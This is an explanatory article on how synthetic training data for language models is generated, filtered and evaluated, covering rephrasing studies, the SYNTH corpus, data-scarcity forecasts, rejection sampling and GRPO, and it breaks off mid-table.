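# Synthetic training data: how it is generated, checked and valued, and whether people can judge it

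## What synthetic training data is and why it is used

Synthetic training data is material that AI models produce and developers use to train AI models. It may be prose, computer code, worked solutions, new tasks, or judgements about which of two answers is better. The older kind of training data comes from people and includes web pages, books, code repositories, and the answers and ratings of paid annotators. Many large language models now learn from both. Phi-1.5 (2023), a small model, was an early attempt to use almost no human text. It learned mainly from machine-written textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Later Phi models went back to including selected web pages, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities.

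A token is a short piece of text that a language model takes in or produces, on average about 0.8 of an English word. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of varied text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and answer in ways people prefer. It includes fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, where each of the model's attempts gets a score (the reward) and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

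The generator is the model that produces synthetic data. A student is a model that learns from the outputs or labels of another model, the teacher. A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a generated item, such as a compiler, a test suite or another language model.

### One turn of the loop

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes in unusual detail how it builds its open Nemotron models, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) includes a small, complete example of synthetic data generation. The engineers wanted more Python exercises, so they extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a standard test of coding ability. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B up to four concepts at a time, and it wrote about 14 million problems combining them. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then wrote solutions until the engineers stopped it at about 23 million problem-solution pairs.

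The engineers then removed solutions that imported software libraries the problem had not specified, and anything that was not valid Python. About 15 million items remained and went into the pretraining data.

None of these checks runs the program, so a function that parses cleanly but returns the wrong number passes. In a pipeline from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), by contrast, the task was to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. The engineers translated 580,000 theorems from online forums into 550,000 Lean statements, let a prover model try each one up to four times with rounds of self-correction, and ended with 300,000 examples whose proofs had compiled. Both pipelines generate candidates from source material, filter them, and train a model on those that pass, but the Lean filter gives a much stronger guarantee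 about the examples it keeps.

A model trained on synthetic data can then generate training data for other models. NVIDIA's (2026) model card for Nemotron 3 Super lists one of the company's older models, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, among the generators of its synthetic data. Most of the other generators come from other developers, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Microsoft's phi-4. Repeating this cycle carelessly can make a model less accurate or its output less varied, a failure known as model collapse.

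### Two meanings of "beyond human data"

People often describe synthetic data as a way to get beyond human data. This phrase mixes two aims, which are to have more training data than people have written and to get better answers than they have written. A method can produce a lot of data without helping to produce better answers.

*It's All Training* introduces SYNTH, a synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages. The source text came to roughly 80 million tokens and the finished corpus to almost 80 billion, about a thousand times as many. One model generated questions about each passage, varying the style, the difficulty and the imagined user. Another generated a line of reasoning and an answer based on the passage. The team then trained a model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on SYNTH, and two otherwise identical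 models on other data, one on ordinary English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model beat the other two by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, even after the other two had received extra training in how to answer test questions.

The multiplication worked, but the facts that the question-and-answer part was built to teach were already in the source articles, and the two generators were trained on the outputs of a much stronger model. Nothing in the design selects for answers better than that model's. Roughly as one would expect, the resulting student model is efficient for its size but weak on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

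Synthetic text can help train a model even when it adds no new knowledge and its generator is no better than human writers. A model learns a fact better from several different wordings than from repetitions of the same sentence. Web pages also rarely explain the reasoning behind a conclusion, and a generator can add it.

Training a model to produce better answers than those already written requires a way to recognise a good answer that no one has written before. A proof checker can do this because it checks a proof of a previously unproved theorem in the same way as one from a textbook. A model trained against an answer key may find a new route to the known answer, but the key cannot reward a better answer than the one it contains.

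(There is a modest middle case. A model that tidies a rambling web page may well produce something better than the page, perhaps better than most pages. That beats the average human text and leaves the best human work where it was.)

### Is human text running out?

The usual argument for wanting more data is that the human supply is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, a June 2024 paper from the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure includes only text good enough to train on, adjusted because models can usefully read the same text more than once, and excludes private messages, images and video. The group's 80% interval for when language models would be using the whole stock ran from 2026 to 2032.

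Much of that spread depends on how much text developers choose to train on. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is ideal for the computing power used, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues projected full use by 2027 if developers train on five times the ideal amount of text, and by 2025 if they train on a hundred times that amount.

Epoch had already revised this forecast once. Its 2022 version estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would use them up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could beat hand-picked sources, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Research also showed that models tolerate repeated training text, which multiplied it again by two to five. Epoch appears not to have published a newer estimate.

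At the end of 2026, the open developers discussed below have not run out of human text. They report training runs of 17 to 25 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning* (2026), the catalogue entry for a model released in August, lists over 20 trillion. Those totals include synthetic and repeated text, and are still less than a tenth of Epoch's central estimate.

Developers are short of text that passes their own filters. NVIDIA lists its English web crawl at 3.36 trillion tokens after filtering and removing duplicates. For earlier models, it had rephrased only the best pages, rewriting them in another form while keeping their content. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it also rephrased pages in the next quality band, drawn from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. NVIDIA says it did this to get more unique high-quality tokens, and the step produced 2.1 trillion.

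Training text can also be scarce in particular languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline for twelve Indian languages in which a model translates English documents, automatic checks accept or reject the translations, and people review a sample. NVIDIA used Indic text, both synthetic and natural, for a tenth of a 100-billion-token training run. In trials, larger shares of Indic text brought further but smaller gains. Some site owners also now block the collection of their pages for AI training, which limits access to existing text.

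In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding. Developers have since reported gains in other domains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers took a smaller model partway through pretraining and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with legal datasets, many of them synthetic, added to the mix. Adding these datasets raised the model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. This is a large gain, but several of the datasets contain the same kinds of question as LegalBench, so part of it may come from practice with the test's format.

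### How much of today's training data is synthetic

The other large disclosure concerns Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. The firm DatologyAI prepared its pretraining data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the project: about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages, about 1 trillion in languages other than English, and about 0.8 trillion of code.

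| Source | Pretraining tokens | What the developer discloses about synthetic text | Stages that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 25 trillion | 2.1 trillion tokens from one round of web rephrasing, plus many smaller sets | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning tasks |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 trillion | Nano's mixture, plus about 9 billion tokens of new specialised exercises | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning tasks |
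| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Filtered and synthetic web text together: about 49% of the first phase, 38% of the second | Pretraining, fine-tuning, training by specialised teachers |
| Sirovatka and colleagues | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion tokens generated | Pretraining |

Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. Sirovatka and colleagues do not give the synthetic share of that mix, but it was about 40% if all 8 trillion synthetic tokens entered the mix once.

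The minimum share of synthetic text in the training data listed for Nemotron 3 Ultra can be estimated from its model card (NVIDIA, 2026). The card lists 14.8 trillion tokens in 226 datasets. The specialised collections that NVIDIA describes as synthetic hold 0.66 trillion tokens, and a larger mixed collection includes 2.1 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. Together these make up nearly a fifth of the listed data. The true share is higher because the mixed collection and the code datasets also contain other synthetic text. The share the model saw in training also depends on which datasets the engineers repeated and which they used only in part.

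There is also no agreed border between synthetic and non-synthetic data. NVIDIA used phi-4 to remove clutter from 428 billion tokens of web pages containing code, while keeping the code intact. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Super lists the result as synthetic. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which describes a model trained on the same dataset, lists it as "Actual". How a dataset of that size is classified can change a model's reported synthetic share by several percentage points.

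The German-English model also shows that developers reuse synthetic data released by others. Its developers trained it on NVIDIA's specialised synthetic collection and a set of NVIDIA's mathematics exercises, each repeated five times. The collection made up 5.9% of the training mix and the exercises another 4.1%.

Synthetic data is also used after pretraining. To fine-tune Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA generated conversations in which language models played the user with a task, the assistant, and the software tools that the assistant called. Another model judged the conversations, and the engineers dropped those in which it found a participant acting against its assigned goal. For reinforcement learning, they included 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific, that were generated along with their answers from reference documents. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised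 teacher models, which then gave the main model token-by-token guidance on its own attempts.

All of this comes from developers who chose to publish. Closed laboratories, which sell access to their models but keep the training data private, disclose little. *It's All Training* notes that many frontier laboratories have built their own synthetic datasets and that none of those datasets are public. Practices at the companies with the strongest models may be quite different, and outsiders have no good way to check.

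### Where tasks come from and where rewards come from

A training example has two parts that may have different origins: the task, and whatever decides that an answer to it is good. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treat these as two axes. Their experience axis concerns who or what supplies the tasks and the environments in which a model practises. Their reward axis concerns the evidence behind the score. They then combine the two into a ladder of five levels, according to how much continuing human work the training needs:

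- L0: a person supplies an answer, preference or judgement for each training item.
- L1: human standards go into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer), which then scores many items.
- L2: the reward comes mainly from somewhere other than human judgement, for example agreement among a model's own answers or the observed result of an action.
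- L3: tasks and environments are themselves generated or discovered during training, within goals that people set.
- L4: tasks, rewards and the model develop together, and people set only the intent and the safety limits and keep an independent check.

A method can score outputs automatically and still be at L0, the bottom level. For example, a program that compares a million outputs with human-written answers is at L0, because every new problem needs another human answer. The levels describe sources of supervision rather than whole training pipelines. Ordinary training from human feedback spans two levels, with the human comparisons at L0 and the reward model built from them at L1.

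The two axes are more useful than the ladder for synthetic data because a project can move along one without moving along the other. The builders of SYNTH took about 3,000 mathematics templates, inserted random new numbers and recomputed each solution symbolically. This gives an almost unlimited supply of tasks, with answers that rest on calculation rather than a model's opinion. For one of the datasets behind Nemotron 3 Super, a model generated multiple-choice questions, a different model answered each of them several times, and the engineers kept the answers that agreed with the majority. Models therefore supplied both the tasks and the evidence for the answers.

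The task axis mostly determines how much data there can be. Whether the answers can improve on human ones depends on the reward axis, and Yang and colleagues point out that each source of reward introduces its own errors. Incomplete tests can reward unintended behaviour. When the reward is based on agreement among a model's attempts, a mistake shared by most of them goes into the training data as the correct answer.

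## Rewriting human documents into new training text

Most of the synthetic pretraining text that developers disclose, including most of Trinity Large's, comes from rephrasing. It is not obvious why this should help, because rephrasing a document adds no new observations about the world.

### The pipeline, step by step

The first step is to choose source documents. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a study from the AI company Hugging Face, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. A classifier had scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and they treated pages scoring 4 or 5 as high quality and those scoring 0 or 1 as low quality. Long documents may need to be split before they are rewritten. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models with Synthetic Data*, Kiyomaru, Oda and colleagues (2026), who worked on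 Japanese, split each document into 512-token pieces and had the generator rewrite each piece separately.

Next comes the prompt, an instruction that an engineer writes once and the pipeline attaches to millions of documents. Suppose a source document contains this invented passage:

> The village library opened in 1954 with 1,200 books. It now holds 9,600 and lends 40 a day, six days a week.

Under a prompt for question-and-answer pairs, a generator might write: "How many books did the library have when it opened? It had 1,200." Under a prompt for tables, it might write:

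| | 1954 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Books held | 1,200 | 9,600 |
| Books lent per day | not given | 40 |

A prompt for maths problems produces this text: "A library holds 9,600 books and lends 40 a day, six days a week. How many weeks does it take to make as many loans as it has books? It makes 40 × 6 = 240 loans a week, and 9,600 ÷ 240 = 40, so it takes 40 weeks."

The question and the table repeat facts from the passage. The maths problem ends in a number that is not in the passage but follows from it. Real outputs are messier. In one sample that Niklaus and colleagues published, a small generator received an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams and an instruction to write a maths problem. It instead produced a question about who Williams was, with a short biography as the answer.

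Prompts also differ in how far they let the generator stray from the source. One of NVIDIA's prompts for its Nemotron-CC dataset includes the line "Do not add or alter details." *MAGA* (Hao, Shen and Li, 2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, is much more permissive. Its generator proposes five combinations of genre and audience for each document, then writes a version for each combination. A first-aid guide might become one text for medical students and another for office workers. The versions are assessed by a model judge, whose instructions allow omissions, a new focus and even new information. The judge marks a version down only if it keeps none of the source's points or has changed so much that the source is unrecognisable. A cleaning step then removes stock phrases such as "Please note that" and drops versions that share very few keywords with their source.

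Most of the cost depends on which model is used as the generator, because it has to write every token. Engineers usually mix the rewritten text with human text before training.

### From WRAP to BeyondWeb

WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training) developed this approach in 2024. Projects such as Phi-1.5 and Cosmopedia, an open collection of machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, relied on a large model to write about a topic mostly from its own knowledge. WRAP's generator only had to restate a web page, so a smaller model was enough. It rewrote pages in four styles: text simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. WRAP made pretraining more than three times as fast. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC extended the idea to about two trillion tokens, with prompts for varied questions, condensed passages, encyclopedic paraphrases and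 lists of facts.

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) introduced BeyondWeb, a rephrasing system from DatologyAI, the firm that later prepared Trinity Large's data. The researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, 60% from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and 40% from a synthetic dataset. The model trained with BeyondWeb data averaged 63.7% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, 58.6% for Cosmopedia and 56.6% for RedPajama alone. After 23 billion tokens, the BeyondWeb model had already matched the RedPajama model's final score.

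DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Some of BeyondWeb's lead over WRAP may also come from choosing better pages, because BeyondWeb rewrote hand-picked pages from a better web corpus, while the version of WRAP in the comparison rewrote RedPajama itself. The smaller experiments in the same paper vary one thing at a time, so they are more useful for working out why rewriting helps.

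### The Hugging Face comparison

Each of these projects had tested its own method against its own baseline. Niklaus and colleagues compared the methods directly. For each rewriting prompt, they trained a new student model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half the tokens came from original high-quality FineWeb pages and half from rewrites of such pages. They usually generated the rewrites with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model family. They averaged each student's scores on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, reasoning, everyday language, maths and tables.

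| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems, plus web text | 15.31 |
| Tables, plus web text | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC prompt), plus web text | 14.58 |
| FAQs, plus web text | 14.45 |
| Tutorials, plus web text | 14.30 |
| DCLM, the best web corpus, alone | 13.77 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases (Nemotron-CC prompt), plus web text | 13.14 |
| Summaries, plus web text | 13.01 |
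| High-quality FineWeb pages alone | 11.82 |
| Knowledge extracted as textbook prose (Nemotron-CC prompt), plus web text | 11.81 |

(The scores cannot be plain percentages of correct answers. DCLM gets 3.9 on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, where guessing would get half of them right. Only the differences matter.)

The four formats that Hugging Face designed all beat DCLM, but of the older prompts, only the one for varied questions clearly did. The paper concludes that most rephrasing methods add negligible value beyond curated web text. That is a fair warning to a developer who could train on DCLM instead. But the rewritten pages came from FineWeb, and nearly every prompt improved on the results from the original pages. Even a plain paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia added 1.3 points.

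The maths format has the highest average score in the table, but it beats DCLM on only six of the twelve benchmarks. It gains a lot on school science questions and on SQuAD v2, which tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage. It loses on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Mixing in original web text recovers part of this loss. Mixing tutorials half and half with web pages raised the score from 12.32 to 14.30, while mixing raised the maths format's score only from 15.20 to 15.31. Rewritten text beat DCLM at every share of the mix from 10% to 90%, by varying amounts.

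Rewriting can also make low-quality pages useful for training, if the rest of the mix is good. Tutorials written from low-quality pages scored 12.99 when mixed with high-quality originals, better than the high-quality originals alone, but only 9.63 when mixed with low-quality originals. Maini and colleagues found a similar result when high-quality web pages always made up half the training text. Filling the other half with low-quality pages gave 45.6%, rewriting those pages first gave 48.6%, and rewriting high-quality pages gave 49.2%. Because filters discard most web pages, rewriting could increase the supply of usable text.

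The Hugging Face study is a weaker test of BeyondWeb because the two prompts it includes under that name, one for continuing a text and one for summarising it, are deliberately naive controls in the BeyondWeb paper. Neither prompt beat DCLM in the Hugging Face study, but in the BeyondWeb paper the full system beat both prompts by about four percentage points.

Hugging Face used its findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four new formats. The company's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2, generated the text in about 14,700 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, took about 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. Student models trained on FinePhrase's tables, again with web text, scored 17.18.

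### How large the generator has to be

FinePhrase's low cost depends on a surprising result about generator size. Niklaus and colleagues had five sizes of Gemma 3 write maths problems, then trained student models of four sizes on those problems. Each row below is a generator and each column is a student.

| Generator | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
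| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator is too small for every student. Increasing generator size beyond 1 billion parameters brings no steady gain, and the 27B generator never beats the 1B one. The 12B generator comes out ahead for the two larger students, but its lead for the 6.2B student is only 0.21 points. When the researchers repeated similar runs with different random seeds, scores typically varied by between 0.16 and 0.49. The table is therefore at most a hint that bigger students can use better generators.

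With the 1.2B student, data from the 27B generator gave better results than data from the 1B generator on seven of the twelve benchmarks. The 1B generator had the higher average because of SQuAD v2, where its student scored 53.8 against 42.1. Larger generators did help with maths, the one skill that the prompt was meant to teach. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose with every step in generator size, from 10.6 to 14.3.

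More complicated instructions need a larger generator. The REWIRE prompt instructs the generator to imagine itself as an expert, plan, reflect on the draft and then write an improved version. With this prompt, the score rose from 13.7 with the 1B generator to 14.6 with the 4B one, then slipped slightly at 12B and 27B. Maini and colleagues also found a higher threshold for generator size. With Meta's Llama models as generators, their students scored 47.3% at 1B, 48.8% at 3B and 49.2% at 8B.

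A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it generates training data. Maini and colleagues compared four generators of between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training data, by a small margin. In the Hugging Face study the best generator was SmolLM2, whose own training had included rewriting exercises, even though its maths was worse than that of Alibaba's Qwen 3. In a sample of maths outputs, only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's, and in a larger sample 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79%. Models trained on SmolLM2's output still did better, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to Qwen's repetitive phrasing. Models this small solve few maths problems whichever generator wrote their data, so errors in that data are unlikely to have much visible effect on their results.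 The same may not hold for a large model that has to do arithmetic.

### SYNTH: questions under constraints

SYNTH takes rewriting much further than FinePhrase. It multiplies its Wikipedia articles about a thousandfold, and SYNTH's own tests use no web text. At that ratio, the main danger is that the generator produces the same few questions over and over. According to *It's All Training*, this happened when the team gave a single large model a rotating set of instructions.

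They therefore trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to write questions, using examples from Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question, a program randomly picks the question type, difficulty, kind of user, language, style and kind of answer. The model must then write a question that fits both the passage and these choices. The same paragraph might get a simple comparison question for a casual reader and a hard prediction question for an expert.

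The right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge in 20% of draws. Half of these draws are negative questions, and the rest are absurd or ambiguous ones. Without them, every question in the corpus would have a confident answer, and a model trained on it would learn to always answer confidently.

A second model then receives the question, its source passage and the most closely related other passage, and writes its reasoning and an answer. The reasoning uses a compact notation with symbols for certainty and doubt. When the team removed the reasoning and retrained the 600-million-parameter model, multiple-choice accuracy barely changed (41.8% against 42.2%), while accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. They ran each version only once.

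On the multiple-choice tests, the model trained on SYNTH scored 42.2%, while the matched models trained on Wikipedia and educational PDFs scored 26.1% and 25.1%. Guessing among four options would give roughly the same result as those two, so the SYNTH model's lead is over models that can't do the tests. The open-ended scores, 24.3% against 10.2% and 13.5%, are better evidence that the model learned something from SYNTH, because guesses are rarely right on those questions.

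SYNTH's narrow knowledge shows on tests such as ARC-Challenge and GeoBench, where models trained on it fall well behind Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size that was trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The choice of source text adds to the problem, because SYNTH used every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the opening summaries of about 40,000 others.

The team also asked its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time, about 500 subjects from the source articles and 600 from other Wikipedia articles. It declined to answer for 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for the first group and 62% for the second. A web-trained model that uses the same number of parameters at a time declined only 7% of the unfamiliar subjects and still got 81% of its checkable claims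 right. SYNTH's refusals therefore work to a degree, but the web-trained model covers the unfamiliar subjects more widely and accurately.

### Why SYNTH wins one comparison and loses the other

SYNTH scored 10.03 in the Hugging Face study, below high-quality FineWeb pages (11.82) and far below DCLM (13.77). Hugging Face and PleIAs ran very different experiments, so this score does not necessarily contradict PleIAs's own results.

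| | Niklaus and colleagues | *It's All Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.2 billion parameters | 600 million parameters |
| Training | 21 billion tokens | 158 billion tokens |
| Form of the test | Three solved examples, then the answer as a continuation of the text | A question in chat form, no examples, with room to reason first |
| Human text in the comparison | DCLM and FineWeb | English Wikipedia and educational PDFs |
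| Post-training | None | None for SYNTH, about 100 million tokens for the others |

The first difference is training length. A student trained on 21 billion tokens sees about a quarter of SYNTH once. The PleIAs model went through the whole corpus roughly twice, and its training loss (its error in predicting the next token) was still falling when the run ended. A model trained on SYNTH has to learn facts, a reasoning notation and a conversational format at the same time, so a short run may make ordinary text look better by comparison. This is a guess, because nobody has published the scores of a SYNTH model at both lengths on the same tests.

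The form of the test probably matters more. Nearly everything in SYNTH is a question followed by reasoning and an answer, and PleIAs tested its model in that form. Hugging Face tested student models on continuing a text, which is what models learn from web pages. Each team's test suited the data it preferred. PleIAs gave its web-trained models some practice at answering questions, but they still scored at chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, which suggests that the practice was too short. Qwen3-0.6B, after full modern post-training, beat the SYNTH model by 4.7 points on the multiple-choice tests.

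The Hugging Face paper leaves it unclear whether the SYNTH student also saw web text. If it did not, it missed a gain of up to two points that the other formats got from being mixed with web text. Its results fit this explanation, since it did badly on HellaSwag (4.7 against DCLM's 9.3), where web text helps most. It also did badly on the trivia questions of TriviaQA (6.1 against 13.8), as one would expect from a corpus built on so few articles. About a fifth of SYNTH is not in English, and the Hugging Face benchmarks are all English.

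The baselines also differed. DCLM covers a huge range of web pages. The Wikipedia model in the PleIAs comparison was trained on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times, far more repetition than a developer would normally choose.

The Hugging Face result is good evidence that SYNTH is a poor substitute for broad web text in a short pretraining run, but it has little bearing on how a finished SYNTH model behaves in conversation. The PleIAs result is good evidence that a small model can learn to answer questions and reason in a single stage of training, from very few source documents. PleIAs did not train a comparison model on a good web corpus with proper post-training, so its result does not show that SYNTH beats that approach.

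### Why rewriting helps

There are four common explanations for why training on rewritten text helps: the new text has a clearer form, has more content per token, avoids harmful repetition, or adds knowledge from the generator. All four can be true at once, and the experiments roughly indicate how much each contributes.

The best-supported explanation for why rewriting helps is that it changes the form of the text. In the Hugging Face study, training on pages rewritten as varied questions and answers raised scores 2.8 points above training on the original pages, about twice the gain from paraphrasing them in encyclopedic prose. Questions may make facts easier to learn, or they may just be practice for benchmarks, which also consist of questions. Leaked test questions are an unlikely cause, since the rewritten text overlapped with the benchmarks slightly less often than the original pages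 did.

Kiyomaru and colleagues have the best evidence on which of the two it is. They trained Japanese models on 72 billion tokens, starting with 9 billion tokens of Japanese web text. They made up the other 63 billion in several ways, including paraphrases of that text, seven more passes over it, and new Japanese web pages. In the 7.2-billion-parameter model, paraphrases beat repetition by about 22 points. That lead shrank to 5.4 points after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the benchmarks' training questions, so that all of them had seen the format. In the 3.8-billion-parameter model, it shrank from 17 points to half a point.

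Fine-tuning also changed the comparison with fresh human text. Before it, paraphrases beat fresh web pages at all three model sizes. Afterwards, fresh pages were well ahead in the 3.8-billion-parameter model and marginally ahead in the largest. Much of the apparent gain from rewriting is therefore familiarity with a format, which a developer can easily add later. Benchmark scores taken straight after pretraining, including Hugging Face's, probably overstate the lasting gain.

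Density explains less of the improvement. Maini and colleagues tested its effect with a one-line prompt for summaries, which shorten a text without otherwise improving it. Student models with 1 billion parameters scored 46.7% after training on 10 billion tokens of web text plus 10 billion tokens of summaries, and 45.5% after training on the same web text twice. Cosmopedia, for which a much larger generator wrote whole textbooks, scored 47.1%, hardly better than the summaries. The full BeyondWeb system reached 50.4%, so density accounts for perhaps a quarter of its gain over repetition. Hugging Face's results were similar, with summaries improving on the source pages by 1.2 points, much less than questions or tables did.

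Training a model twice on the same text does little harm. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, the second pass lowered scores by 0.7 points compared with fresh text, too little to explain BeyondWeb's advantage. The harm grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. After eight passes over the same Japanese text, Kiyomaru and colleagues' 7.2-billion-parameter model scored lower than their 1.8-billion-parameter one.

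*Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the ByteDance work on genres and audiences, compares rewriting with repetition in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In one test, detailed in the earlier version, the researchers had 50 billion tokens of good text and 450 billion of ordinary web text, and wanted to train on 700 billion. They could either use the good text five times or use it once and add 200 billion tokens of rewritten versions.

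| Gain over repeating the whole mixture evenly | 377M | 1.7B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good text five times | +0.89 | +1.53 | +1.23 | +1.41 |
| Good text once, plus rewritten versions | +1.46 | +2.67 | +3.59 | +3.73 |

Repeating the good text gave about the same benefit at every model size above the smallest, while the benefit of rewriting kept growing. This is the strongest reason to think that rephrasing will stay useful in larger models, for which the scores of Hugging Face's small student models are a weak guide. However, models trained on rewritten text became worse at predicting ordinary held-out text, even as their benchmark scores rose. Hao and colleagues argue that this measure depends heavily on the choice of test text, but the result also fits Hugging Face's finding that models learn less about everyday language from rewritten text.

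Knowledge from the generator is the hardest explanation to isolate, because every generator has been trained on far more text than the documents it is given. Maini and colleagues came close. They cut web texts in half, kept only the second halves and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continue them in its own words. Given a first half, Llama could have completed it from memory, since the texts might have been in its own training data. Student models trained on the second halves and the continuations scored 46.2%, the same as those trained on both original halves. The continuations made up for the missing human text, and the researchers accept that Llama's own knowledge may be the reason.

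Prompts that stick closely to the source leave the generator less room to add its own knowledge. Generators that know more do not, on average, produce better data through ordinary rephrasing, which suggests that added knowledge is not its main benefit. ByteDance's permissive rules, however, allow new information, and the rewritten text raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score from 5% to 20%. The gain could come from facts the generator added or from practice at giving short answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

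The maths results are the clearest sign that something passes from generator to student. Every size of Gemma 3 worked from the same web pages, so only the problems and worked steps differed, and the students' scores on school maths rose with each larger generator. A page about a library, for example, contains the numbers for a problem, but the generator has to work out the solution itself.

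## Training on a model's own solutions and self-made tasks

When a model writes worked solutions to problems, some will be wrong. If the developer already has the right answers, a program can discard the solutions that fail to match them, and the developer can train the model on the rest. People still supply the problems in this simplest version of the method, while in self-play a model writes both the problems and the solutions.

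### Keeping the solutions that check out

In rejection sampling, the developer takes problems with known answers, has the model attempt each one many times, keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. The improved model can then attempt the problems again.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR* to teach a language model to reason in writing. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and a large set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J wrote some reasoning before each answer, and they kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. Questions that the model always got wrong would never enter the training set this way, so for those they showed GPT-J the correct answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint.

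GPT-J scored 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone and 72.5% with STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. People supplied the questions and answers but hardly any of the reasoning. (With five options per question, some of the reasoning that passed must have reached the right letter by luck.)

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts that rejection sampling ignores, by making the model less likely to repeat them. If a program scores the attempts, for example by comparing answers with a key or running a test suite, the score is called a verifiable reward.

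A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward. The method then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. Yang and colleagues give the formula for this quantity, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and limits how much a single update can change the model. An older method, PPO, commonly needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

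Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so rare successes get more weight.

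If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a model with probability *p* of solving a problem and a group of *G* attempts, the chance of this is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight attempts, the formula gives these chances of a useful group:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance that the group contains both successes and failures |
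|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
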